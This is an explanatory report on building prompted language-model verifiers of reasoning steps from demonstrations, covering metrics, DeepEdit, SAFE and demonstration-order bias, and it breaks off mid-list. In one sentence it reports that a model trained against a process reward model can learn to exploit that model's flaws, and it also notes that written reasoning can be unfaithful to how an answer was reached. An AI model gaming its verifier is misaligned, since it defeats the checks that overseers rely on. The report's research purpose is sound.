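# Prompted language models as verifiers of reasoning steps: how they are built from demonstrations and how reliable they are

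## What does it mean for a language model to verify a reasoning step?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for each token that could come next, adds one of them to the sequence, and repeats. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, which fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. After that, a user can often give it a new task by describing the task in the prompt.

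The prompt can also contain solved examples, called demonstrations. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use grammar correction as an illustration. Their prompt shows a faulty sentence with its corrected form, then gives a new faulty sentence for the model to fix. When a model adapts to a task from demonstrations, this is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, so the adaptation lasts only while the demonstrations remain in the prompt. In step checking, a demonstration is a reasoning step together with its correct verdict.

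Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate work before answering. The full written sequence is called a chain, and a reasoning step is any part of it that can be judged separately. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated every line as a step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first error. They found that line breaks alone gave very uneven steps, some of them fragments and others long paragraphs with several inferences, so they had a language model redo the breaks. If a verifier rejects a paragraph that contains four inferences, the rejection doesn't show which of them is bad.

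To verify a reasoning step, a language model reads the step with its context and accepts or rejects it. This can catch a mistake before later steps build on it. For example, a program can sample several possible next steps and continue only from those that pass. The verdicts can also become training data. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a prompted model judges each step of a solution without seeing the right answer, and those judgments are then used to train a dedicated checker. A third use is to help people oversee a model's work. Zheng and colleagues want automated error-finding for work that people struggle to evaluate themselves, and long outputs raise the same problem even when each line is easy, since nobody has time to read them in full. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that written reasoning helps only if something checks each step.

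### The task, stated formally

Write *q* for the question, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁ for the steps so far, *r*ᵢ for the candidate step and *c* for a constraint, meaning a stated condition that the step must satisfy. A verifier is then a function

*v*(*q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ, *c*) ∈ {0, 1},

where 1 means that the step satisfies the constraint and 0 that it does not. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) has a more compact version, with a separate function from text to {0, 1} for each constraint. Its constraints are relevance, mathematical accuracy and logical consistency with earlier steps.

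An arithmetic check needs only the candidate step, a consistency check needs the earlier steps, and a relevance check needs the question. The 2024 system leaves most of the arithmetic check to ordinary software. The language model extracts the formula, and a program computes it. A correct step must meet all three constraints, but a step that meets them can still be wrong because it applies the wrong formula.

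Two labels are sometimes too few for judging a step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) let human labellers mark a step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that are subtly misleading or technically valid but unhelpful. Anyone who needs a yes or no must still decide whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative.

### Four questions about one chain

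Consider a problem from *General Purpose Verification*, lightly reworded. Concert tickets cost $40. Mr Doe buys 10. Mr Benson buys 12 and gets 5% off each ticket beyond the tenth. How much does Mr Benson pay? A model answers:

1. Mr Doe's tickets cost 10 × $40 = $400.
2. At full price, Mr Benson's cost 12 × $40 = $480.
3. His discount is 2 × ($40 − $38) = $4, or $2 a ticket.
4. His discount is therefore $0.02 a ticket.
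5. After the discount he pays $480 − 2 × $2 = $478.
6. So Mr Benson pays $476.

When a messy chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, how a verifier should judge it depends on what the verifier is asked to check.

*Does the step satisfy one named constraint?* Step 1 passes on arithmetic but fails on relevance, since nobody asked about Mr Doe. Step 4 contradicts step 3, and step 5 gets a subtraction wrong. A verdict on one constraint is weak evidence about the others, and a verifier's skill at checking one may be weak evidence of its skill at checking another. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria in the literature into groundedness (agreement with the facts given), validity (freedom from errors of inference), coherence (whether earlier steps supply what this one needs) and utility (whether the step helps to reach the answer). Comparing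 published results, they found that evaluators good at validity were usually good at coherence too, but that skill at groundedness was only weakly related to skill at validity. A verifier that is good at detecting conflicts with the given facts therefore needs a separate test before anyone trusts it to judge whether a step follows.

The question *Is the step correct?* is broader and vaguer. Step 1 is correct, though useless. Step 6 is harder to judge because $476 is the true figure but contradicts the line just above it. A judge who takes "correct" to mean "true" will accept step 6, and one who takes it to mean "follows from the previous step" will reject it. Lee and Hockenmaier found both readings in use. Researchers working on factual and commonsense reasoning tend to check whether earlier steps entail the new one, while those working on mathematics tend to check whether the calculation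 or conclusion is accurate.

A verifier can also be given the whole chain and asked to find the first error. In *ProcessBench* it must return the index of the earliest faulty step, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. For the ticket chain the answer is 3, which is step 4, assuming that irrelevance is not an error. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as correct. If a step finds *x* = 2 where it should find 3, the later algebra may be valid but useless because it relies on the wrong value.

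Others do label the later steps, but by different rules. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake and labelled everything from that point on as incorrect, which would include steps 4, 5 and 6. *PRISM* (2026), a system that uses step verdicts to guide a model's reasoning, has a prompt that automatically marks down a later step only if it depends on the wrong one. Step 6 might then count as correct, since $476 does follow from steps 2 and 3. Two datasets can therefore give the same step opposite labels even if no annotator made a mistake.

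Checking whether the final answer is right often requires no language model, because a program can compare it with a key. But a right answer is weak evidence that the steps are right. Experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the *ProcessBench* solutions that reached correct answers to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those that did so on the hardest olympiad-level set. Open models from 2024 and earlier wrote these solutions, so the percentages are dated. Such errors still matter because checking the final answer misses them, which is why Uesato and colleagues reported them separately.

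These questions overlap in practice, since a model can go through the steps before judging a final answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this overlap, and found that rewarding a model only for correct judgments of final answers also improved its checking of steps. The questions are still different, so a model's score on one does not measure how well it does on another.

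None of the four concerns what happened inside the model that wrote the chain. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates validity, whether the written reasoning is sound, from faithfulness, whether it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. A step verifier reads only the text, so it can accept every line of a sound argument that played no part in producing the answer.

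### Prompted and trained verifiers

A prompted verifier, also called a "critic model" or "LLM judge", is a general language model set up to check reasoning steps by its prompt alone. The prompt contains the question, the earlier steps, the step to be checked and an instruction, often with demonstrations. Software then converts the model's output into a verdict. In *General Purpose Verification*, for example, the phrase "not relevant" becomes a 0. *PRISM* asks for one line per step, with a note of at most twelve words and a score of +1, 0 or −1. The model can also be used without a written verdict. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) place a plus or minus sign after each step and read the probability the model assigns to each sign.

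A trained verifier is a model whose weights have been adjusted for verification, usually using labelled steps. One that scores each step of a chain is called a process reward model (PRM). According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the labels come mostly from human annotators or from sampled continuations. Lightman and colleagues used human annotators and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. In the cheaper method, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the known answer. This measures how likely the step is to lead to the right answer more than whether the step is correct. Step 5 of the ticket chain is false, but the model recovered in the next line. If it usually did so, the step would get a good label. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that PRMs inherit bias from imperfect labels, and that a model trained to score well with a PRM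 can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws.

A discriminative PRM outputs a number directly, typically the probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues' PRM predicts a single token after each step, so one pass over a solution scores every step. These probabilities can also be used to locate the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues calculate the probability that the first error falls at step *j* by multiplying the probability that step *j* is wrong by the probabilities that each earlier step is right. If three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, the first error falls at step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Accepting or rejecting a step requires a threshold, and raising it rejects more faulty steps but also more sound ones.

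A generative PRM writes out its reasoning before it gives the label. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains one for systems that look up documents while they reason, so it has to check both the logic of a step and its support in the retrieved passages. A generative PRM's output can look just like a prompted verifier's, and the terms are used loosely. Xiao and Zhu, for example, apply "generative verification" to an ordinary model prompted for a critique. In this report, a model counts as a prompted verifier if nobody has trained its weights for the task, however much it writes.

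### Counting the wrong verdicts

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance lets through a step that is wrong or breaks the constraint. A false rejection throws out a sound one. Suppose a verifier checks 100 steps, of which 90 are sound and 10 faulty:

| | Sound steps (90) | Faulty steps (10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Verifier accepts** | 81 correct acceptances | 4 false acceptances |
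| **Verifier rejects** | 9 false rejections | 6 correct rejections |

It gives the right verdict on 87 steps, so its plain accuracy is 87%. A "verifier" that accepts everything without looking scores 90%. Balanced accuracy removes this absurdity by averaging the share of sound steps accepted and the share of faulty steps rejected:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (81/90 + 6/10) = ½ × (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.75.

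The accept-everything rule gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50, the same as a coin toss.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using balanced accuracy to choose between language-model judges, and the choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. In one of their cases, only 8.3% of the items were violations. One judge caught 57% of the violations, while another caught 76% but raised more false alarms. The first judge had higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the second had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

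A verifier with mediocre balanced accuracy also makes the difference between two models look smaller than it is. The real difference is multiplied by twice the balanced accuracy minus one, which is 0.5 for the verifier in the table. If one model makes faulty steps 10% of the time and another 20%, this verifier will reject 15% of the first model's steps and 20% of the second's, so a gap of ten points looks like five.

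Balanced accuracy treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad, which suits comparing models better than it suits some uses of a verifier. A false rejection may only require another attempt at the step, while a false acceptance can invalidate every later step that depends on it. It is therefore better to report both error rates when a source gives them. The main metric in *ProcessBench* is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions, where the verifier must find the exact first error, and the accuracy on correct solutions. Zheng and colleagues call this F1, although the usual F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

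From here on, this report calls the two errors "false acceptance" and "false rejection", whatever terms a source uses, because researchers disagree about what counts as positive in "false positive" and "false negative". In Collot and colleagues' safety example, the positive class is a violation, so a false positive is a false alarm, the equivalent of rejecting a sound step. Lightman and colleagues use "false positives" for solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning and that an answer check wrongly passes, which are false acceptances.

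## How is a verifier built from a few demonstrations?

A prompted verifier's verdicts depend on the model, the wording of the prompt and the rule for reading the reply. In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built four such verifiers and measured how often each was right, which makes their system a useful example.

### The task behind DeepEdit

DeepEdit is a knowledge-editing method, meaning that it gets a language model to answer according to new facts that contradict what the model learned in training. The questions are "multi-hop", so the answer depends on a chain of several facts. One example is the question of which continent the writer of *1984* died on, given the edited facts that George Orwell died in Bucharest and that Bucharest is in North America. The correct answer is North America. The model may have learned in training that Orwell died in London, so it has to set that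 fact aside at the right step in the chain and reason from the two false facts as if they were true.

The questions come from a collection called MQuAKE, where each has between one and four edited facts. DeepEdit keeps the edited facts for many questions in one database, so it must also find the few that matter. Wang and colleagues wrote down four constraints that a good chain should meet:

- **Conciseness:** no step repeats another.
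- **Coherence:** neighbouring steps connect.
- **Receptiveness:** no step conflicts with an edited fact.
- **Pertinence:** every step is relevant to the question.

(The paper's wording for conciseness is that every step should be "identical". Since the point of the constraint is to remove loops, this must be a slip for "distinct".)

### Writing the prompt

A designer first has to decide what the verifier should check. DeepEdit uses a separate verifier, with its own prompt, for each constraint. A single question such as "Is this a good step?" would leave "good" undefined, and a rejection wouldn't show which constraint the step broke. However, using separate verifiers requires more calls to the model.

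Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, chose a compromise for checking competition mathematics. Their verifier gets one prompt per step, but the prompt names several kinds of error: guessing from examples, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies. If *e*ⱼ is 1 when error type *j* is present and 0 when it is absent, the verdict is

*v* = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₘ),

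so one error of any kind is enough for a rejection. They left calculation errors off the list because ordinary software can catch many of those.

Naming the errors in the prompt helped a lot. Guo and colleagues measured verifiers by their F1 score at detecting flawed solutions. The list of errors raised F1 from 57.6 to 74.3 for the open model QwQ-32B and from 73.7 to 83.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's o1-mini gained less, and its score fell from 86.2 to 77.2 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gains will probably be smaller on other datasets, where the list may not fit as well. The human annotators had sorted flawed solutions into these same categories, so the list described what they were looking for.

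Wang and colleagues treat every check as binary classification on a pair of sentences. For coherence, the pair is two neighbouring steps. The natural pairs for the other constraints are the candidate step with an earlier step (conciseness), with an edited fact (receptiveness) or with the question (pertinence). Pairs keep the prompt short, and they suit MQuAKE, where each step usually starts from the person or place the previous step found. They work less well when a step depends on more than the step just before it. In the ticket problem above, step 5 subtracts a discount found in step 3 from a total found in step 2, so a verifier that receives only steps 4 and 5 can't tell where the $480 came from.

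At the other extreme, Guo and colleagues supply the problem, the step in question, and all the earlier and later steps. The later steps show where the argument is heading, but the prompt instructs the model to judge the step only on what came before it. Nothing enforces that instruction, so the model could accept an unjustified claim because a later step justifies it. The paper's ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) don't cover the choice to include later steps. The context also depends on how the designer divides the chain into steps. Guo and colleagues join any step shorter than 12 tokens to its neighbour so that the verifier always has enough content to judge.

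The instruction then has to define the constraint and, equally important, specify what to ignore. In DeepEdit, the verifier should ignore whether a step is true. "Bucharest is in North America" is false, but the chain depends on it, and asking the model whether the step is correct could lead it to reject the step.

The demonstrations come after the instruction. By default, each DeepEdit prompt has two positive and two negative demonstrations, which Wang and colleagues drew at random from MQuAKE. A prompt with only positive examples would give the model a run of "yes" answers to continue, so both labels should appear. The choice and order of examples can change the verdicts, as the next section explains.

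Finally, the prompt should end exactly where the verdict belongs. The following complete prompt for checking coherence is an illustration, not DeepEdit's own wording.

```
Decide whether the second step carries on from the first. It does
if it gives a new fact about the person, place or thing that the
first step arrived at. Do not judge whether either step is true:
some of the facts are deliberately false. Answer "yes" or "no".

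First step: The author of "Emma" is Jane Austen.
Second step: Jane Austen was a citizen of Norway.
Carries on: yes

First step: The author of "Dracula" is Bram Stoker.
Second step: The capital of Peru is Lima.
Carries on: no

First step: The iPhone is a product of Apple.
Second step: Apple has its headquarters in Lyon.
Carries on: yes

First step: Marie Curie's husband was Pierre Curie.
Second step: Marie Curie came from Warsaw.
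Carries on: no

First step: The writer of "1984" is George Orwell.
Second step: George Orwell died in Bucharest.
Carries on:
```

The model continues the text, and after four examples the most likely continuation is a single "yes" or "no". Both positive examples contain a false fact, to reinforce the instruction about truth. The two negative examples differ in difficulty. *Dracula* and Lima are unrelated, and random sampling produces such pairs very often. The Curie pair is a near miss because the second step shares a name with the first but goes back to Marie instead of on to Pierre. Random sampling would rarely produce a pair like this, so a designer who wants near misses has to write them or search for them.

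A prompt can also fix the format without demonstrations. In *Zero-Shot Verification-guided Chain of Thoughts*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2025) built a zero-shot step verifier, meaning one with no demonstrations, to avoid having to choose or write examples for every new kind of problem. They give the model the question and the chain so far, ask it to double-check the last step, and offer two options, (A) for yes and (B) for no. They then begin the model's reply with "Answer: (", so it has little left to write except a letter.

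The code that reads the reply needs a rule for replies that don't follow the expected format. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's code accepts a step if "A)" appears anywhere in the reply and rejects it otherwise. A garbled reply about a sound step therefore becomes a false rejection, and a reply that discusses option A) before settling on B would become a false acceptance. Counting unreadable replies separately is better, because otherwise a formatting problem looks like bad judgment by the verifier.

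### Three ways to read the verdict

Suppose, at the end of the coherence prompt, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.56 and "no" 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens.

**The probability of "yes".** The code can ignore the other tokens and compute

*p* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70.

The verifier accepts the step if *p* is above a threshold that the designer chooses. This method takes a single token of output, and *p* shows how close the decision was. It requires the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model don't always provide.

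**A single sampled word.** Alternatively, the code can have the model write one word. The word depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, here "yes". This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, so the code cannot distinguish a *p* of 0.51 from a *p* of 0.99. At temperature 1 the same prompt would give "no" in three out of ten readable replies. Wang and colleagues designed DeepEdit for models that return only text, so it has to use the words of the reply, and they set the temperature to 0.

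**A verdict after reasoning.** The model can also write out an analysis before it commits itself. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea compared this directly with an immediate answer. In the reasoning version, the words "Let's double-check step by step" replace the opening bracket, and the model may write up to 512 tokens instead of two. They tested both versions on 2,000 chains for grade-school mathematics problems, half with a right final answer and half with a wrong one. The verifiers were two small open models, SOLAR 10.7B and Phi-3 Mini:

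| Verifier | Right-answer chains accepted | Wrong-answer chains rejected | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOLAR, immediate answer | 98.8% | 12.7% | 55.8% |
| SOLAR, after reasoning | 93.1% | 74.7% | 83.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini, immediate answer | 96.9% | 22.7% | 59.8% |
| Phi-3 Mini, after reasoning | 90.2% | 60.2% | 75.2% |

The models accepted nearly every chain when they answered at once. When they reasoned first, they wrongly rejected a few more good chains but caught several times as many bad ones. Reasoning first didn't help on commonsense questions, where both models' accuracy stayed between 45% and 54%, close to chance, whether or not they reasoned first.

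These figures are for whole chains, because Ray Chowdhury and Caragea had no labels for individual steps. They counted a chain as accepted if the verifier passed every step, and as correct if its final answer was right, even if some of its steps were faulty. Still, the gap between 12.7% and 74.7% is too large for noisy labels to explain. A more serious problem with the comparison is that they recorded only the letter of the immediate answer, not its probability. A model that favours "yes" on every step may still give it a lower probability on the bad ones, in which case a threshold well above 0.5 would have caught some of them with almost no extra computation.

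A verifier can reason before its verdict and still give a graded score if the score is the probability of the verdict token at the end. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea use a looser version of this idea to choose among candidate steps. They take *s*, the average log-probability of all the tokens in the verifier's reply. The verification score is *s* if the verifier accepts the step and log(1 − eˢ) if it rejects it. They average this score with the per-token log-probability that the model assigned to the step when it wrote it, and convert the result back to a number between 0 and 1.

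Suppose the tokens of the reply have a typical probability of 0.9 and those of the step 0.8. An acceptance then scores √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85 and a rejection √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28. The 0.9 is a fair measure of the model's confidence in its verdict if the reply is little more than a letter. But in a 200-token analysis, only one or two tokens state the verdict, so the number mostly reflects how predictable the prose was. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also found that the score worked best with the step's own probability included, so some of its value must come from how confidently the model wrote the step rather than from verification.

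### From verdicts to a search

A verdict is only useful if something happens as a result. In DeepEdit, the verdicts decide which edited facts enter the chain. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model writes one step from memory, at temperature 0. If that step is the final answer, the search ends.
2. The system retrieves the two edited facts closest in meaning to that step. To measure closeness, it uses BERT, a small older language model, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers.
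3. The verifiers check the closer fact. If it passes all four constraints, it takes the place of the model's own step.
4. If it fails, the verifiers check the other fact. If both fail, the model's own step stays.

In the Orwell example, the model might write that George Orwell died in London. The nearest edited fact is that he died in Bucharest. This fact connects to the previous step (the writer of *1984* is George Orwell), repeats nothing, agrees with the edited facts and is relevant to the question, so it replaces the model's step. The model then continues from Bucharest. If it writes that Bucharest is in Europe, the second edited fact replaces that step in the same way.

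This is a depth-first search, which follows one candidate as far as it goes. A breadth-first search would instead extend every valid candidate. With *c* valid candidates at each of *h* steps, it would build *cʰ* chains, or 81 for three candidates and four steps, while DeepEdit builds one. To choose among valid candidates, Wang and colleagues rank edited facts above the model's own step, because the model can't have learned those facts already, and closer facts above more distant ones.

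The algorithm in the *DeepEdit* paper never goes back to earlier candidates, so a single false acceptance permanently adds an irrelevant fact to the chain. False rejections are just as bad. If the verifier wrongly rejects Bucharest, London stays and the answer comes out as Europe, because the algorithm doesn't try a fact a second time. The project page describes a different version, which stores accepted candidates in a stack and goes back to them if a chain doesn't reach an answer.

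On 3,000 MQuAKE questions, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct answered 47.2% correctly with DeepEdit and 29.9% with MeLLo, an earlier method that uses one long prompt for both writing the steps and comparing them with retrieved facts. The two methods differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't measure how good the verifiers are.

### How good are DeepEdit's verifiers?

Wang and colleagues tested them separately. They took some 4,000 pairs of steps from correct MQuAKE chains as positives, and made an equal number of negatives by pairing steps from different questions. Each verifier had to say whether a pair satisfied its constraint:

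| Accuracy | Conciseness | Coherence | Receptiveness | Pertinence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 82.3% | 77.9% | 86.3% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 92.8% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 86.7% |

They summarise accuracy as around 80% for Llama 2 and over 90% for GPT-3.5, which is fair except that GPT-3.5 scored below 90% on pertinence. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones. Because half the pairs were positive, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, but it doesn't show how many of the errors were false acceptances and how many were false rejections.

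A candidate has to pass all four checks, so the errors compound. If the four verifiers' errors were independent, GPT-3.5 would get all four verdicts right on about 68% of candidates (0.928 × 0.915 × 0.922 × 0.867) and Llama 2 on about 43%. The errors probably overlap, which would make the real figures somewhat higher.

The bigger problem is that the negative examples may be too easy. They pair steps from unrelated questions, which usually have no name in common, while neighbouring steps in a correct chain usually do. A program that accepted any pair with a shared name might do very well on this test, and Wang and colleagues report no such baseline. In actual use, the verifiers have a harder task because they must judge the two facts in the database that most resemble the model's step, for instance the place of death of some other novelist. High accuracy on random pairs is weak evidence of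 accuracy on these closer candidates.

It's unclear what the test measured for two of the constraints, conciseness and receptiveness. Steps from different questions don't repeat each other, so they satisfy conciseness, and they rarely contradict each other, so nearly all of them satisfy receptiveness. A perfect conciseness verifier would accept these "negatives" and score about 50%, yet GPT-3.5 scored 92.8%. Perhaps Wang and colleagues made the negatives for these constraints in a way the paper doesn't describe. Or perhaps the demonstrations had similar negatives, and all four verifiers were judging only whether the two sentences belong together.

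In a more reassuring experiment from the same paper, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same questions with a database that held only edited facts from other questions. Every retrieved fact was therefore a realistic distraction, since the system had picked it for its similarity to the model's step. GPT-3.5 answered 55.7% of the questions correctly without an editing method, 55.5% with DeepEdit, and 54.2% with MeLLo. So GPT-3.5's verifiers seldom accepted a fact that spoiled the answer. They may have accepted others that did no harm, and the experiment can't detect false rejections, because no retrieved fact should have been accepted.

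The ablation tests whether each of the four constraints contributes by removing one at a time. Accuracy is 49.1% with all four and between 42.9% and 46.6% with one missing. The ablation table labels the 49.1% score as GPT-3.5, but the main results and the project page give that score to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and give GPT-3.5 47.2%. If only the label is wrong, the drops are 2.5 to 6.2 points and each constraint appears to contribute clearly. If the runs with a missing constraint used GPT-3.5, the proper baseline is 47.2% and the drops are 0.6 to 4.3 points. A drop of 0.6 points on 3,000 questions could easily be chance.

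The answer key also adds some noise. Wang and colleagues found that in 998 of the 3,000 questions, a fact edited for another question can make the official answer wrong, so they released a cleaned set of 2,002 questions. Two of them later co-wrote *MQuAKE-Remastered* with Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), who state in the subtitle that work on such questions can advance only with reliable evaluations.

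Wang and colleagues report no results for other numbers of examples, for hand-picked examples, or for a prompt without examples. Their results therefore don't show whether the two-plus-two default is an excellent choice or whether the instruction alone would work as well.

DeepEdit also dismisses the alternative of training a classifier for each constraint as inefficient in data and time, but doesn't test it. The claim about data is hard to reconcile with the paper's own test set, which provided thousands of labelled pairs without human labelling. BERT, which DeepEdit already runs to retrieve facts, is small enough to train quickly on that many pairs. A classifier trained on random negatives would probably learn to look for shared names and little else, but the negatives cause that problem, and it also affects demonstrations drawn the same way.

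### SAFE: a trained verifier that explains its rejections

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) also checks multi-hop answers one step at a time, but against passages of text supplied with the question. Its verifier is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on about 11,500 examples with labels and corrections from the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The paper calls the system an "LLM-as-verifier" framework, but the term refers here to a trained verifier rather than one built by prompting alone.

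Every step in SAFE must be a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (George Orwell, died in, London), which makes it small enough to check against a passage. The verifier checks for errors in a fixed order. It looks first for procedural errors such as loops and breaks in the chain, which correspond roughly to DeepEdit's conciseness and coherence. It then looks for names or relations the passages don't support, wrong relations between things the passages do mention, and a wrong final answer. When it rejects a step, it returns the type of error, a diagnosis in plain language and guidance on how to fix it. The generating model can then try up to three times to write a better step, whereas DeepEdit can only swap in a ready-made fact.

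Across five generating models and three sets of questions, average accuracy was 76.7% with no checking, 75.2% when the models were prompted to check their own steps, and 85.6% with SAFE. The pattern was the same for GPT-5.4 mini, a newer and stronger model, though it was tested on only 300 questions. Its accuracy was 86.7% with no checking, 84.3% with self-checking and 90.0% with SAFE.

The comparison seems to count against prompted verifiers, but it doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of using a different model, since SAFE's verifier is usually not the model that wrote the step. The Qwen3-8B results come closest to separating the two, because the writer and verifier start from the same model. Qwen3-8B scored 80.6% unchecked, 77.5% when it checked itself and 86.3% when a fine-tuned copy checked it. So training seems to matter a good deal. Kwon and colleagues didn't test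 a separate model with a DeepEdit-style prompt and a few demonstrations, which would have been the fairest comparison.

The gains reflect advice about what to write instead, as well as verdicts. When given the diagnosis without this advice, three of the generating models kept only about half to two-thirds of their improvement over no checking.

SAFE's training data were more targeted than DeepEdit's random negatives. Kwon and colleagues had the larger model plant specific errors in valid chains, so that each faulty step appeared in an otherwise sensible context. They then looked at the mistakes the first version of the verifier made in practice, such as confusing two similar names, and added 848 examples of the same kinds. This addition raised average accuracy by 2.9 points.

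## How does the choice of demonstrations change the verdicts?

SAFE's verifier trained on thousands of labelled examples, while a prompted verifier may see only four. If *x* is the step to check and *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ are the demonstrations, the verifier computes

P(yes | *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ, *x*),

so the examples can only act as text that comes before the question. Four of them are too few to teach a model what a valid inference is. They can still make it more or less inclined to say "yes", sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with reasoning.

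Most of the research on this dates from 2021 and 2022, when GPT-3 was a leading model, and concerns simple tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The same mechanisms could affect a yes-or-no verifier. The effects were very large in those older models, but the one direct test on step verifiers described below found small effects.

### What a model takes from an example

A demonstration shows the label names, the layout, the kind of text to expect and the rule that connects inputs to labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these by corrupting one at a time. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. They ran each model in two ways. The "direct" method predicts the label from the input, as a verifier does. The "channel"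 method predicts the input from each label and chooses the label that makes the input most likely.

| Change to the demonstrations | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Random labels instead of the correct ones | 0 to 5 points |
| Sentences from an unrelated source instead of the task's own inputs | 3 to 16 points in most setups |
| Random English words instead of the label names | 5 to 16 points for direct models |

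Random labels in the demonstrations did surprisingly little harm. Min and colleagues concluded that the models learned the label names and the kind of text from the demonstrations, but learned the rule for assigning labels mostly from their original training. They also found little benefit from using more than eight examples.

The labels in a verifier's prompt may still matter. Several of the direct models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so wrong labels could not make them much worse. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. The tasks were also familiar ones, such as sentiment and paraphrase, where the label names alone may be enough for a model to identify the task. A verifier's rule can be much stranger. DeepEdit's verifiers, for example, have to accept steps that are false, and a model is unlikely to infer that from the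 words "yes" and "no".

Later results fit the idea that demonstrations help most when they supply information the model couldn't guess. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on grading the fluency of summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet matched the human grade 4.5% of the time with no examples and 35.6% with one example per grade. The model could presumably recognise fluent prose already, and the examples gave it some idea of how the raters used the scale. In *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025), worked examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 56.2% to 77.0% on puzzles about assigning people to teams. On ordinary mathematics problems, accuracy was 76.4% without them and 75.2% with them.

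### Balance and order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Depending on the choice and order of the four, accuracy ranged from near chance to near the best systems of the time. Order alone could move it from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced the instability to three biases:

- Majority-label bias: the model favours the label that appears most often in the prompt. With a single example, it often just repeats that example's label. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.
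- Recency bias: the model favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so recency can outweigh the majority.
- Common-token bias: the model favours words that were common in its training text. On the 14-topic task, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally frequent.

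Demonstrations sampled from real chains will be mostly sound steps, which would push such a model towards false acceptances. Putting all the faulty steps last would push it towards false rejections. The coherence prompt in the previous section alternates two examples of each label but ends on a "no", so even that prompt might have tilted an early model slightly towards rejection.

An order of demonstrations that works well with one model may work badly with another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four film reviews, two positive and two negative, on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. An order that gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the orders was only 0.05. Lu and colleagues also compared only the patterns of labels,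 such as positive, positive, negative, negative, and none was consistently best. Recency bias therefore can't fully explain the effect of order, since it would have favoured the same patterns in every model.

On easy tasks, accuracy varied less for larger models. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.6 points on film reviews, but 2.8 and 5.1 points on two tests of textual entailment, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Entailment is the closest of these tasks to checking a reasoning step, so the film-review figure probably understates how much a verifier's accuracy would vary.

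More recent work hasn't made the problem go away. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of order from the effect of which examples the designer picks, and concludes that order is significant and that universally good orders are hard to find. (It also describes Zhao and colleagues as blaming over-reliance on early examples, which is the wrong way round.)

### Correcting the bias

If the prompt makes a model lean towards "yes", one remedy is to measure the lean and remove it. Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration:

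1. Keep the demonstrations, but replace the item to be judged with something empty, such as "N/A". Record the probability of each label.
2. Divide the label probabilities for the real item by those for the empty one.
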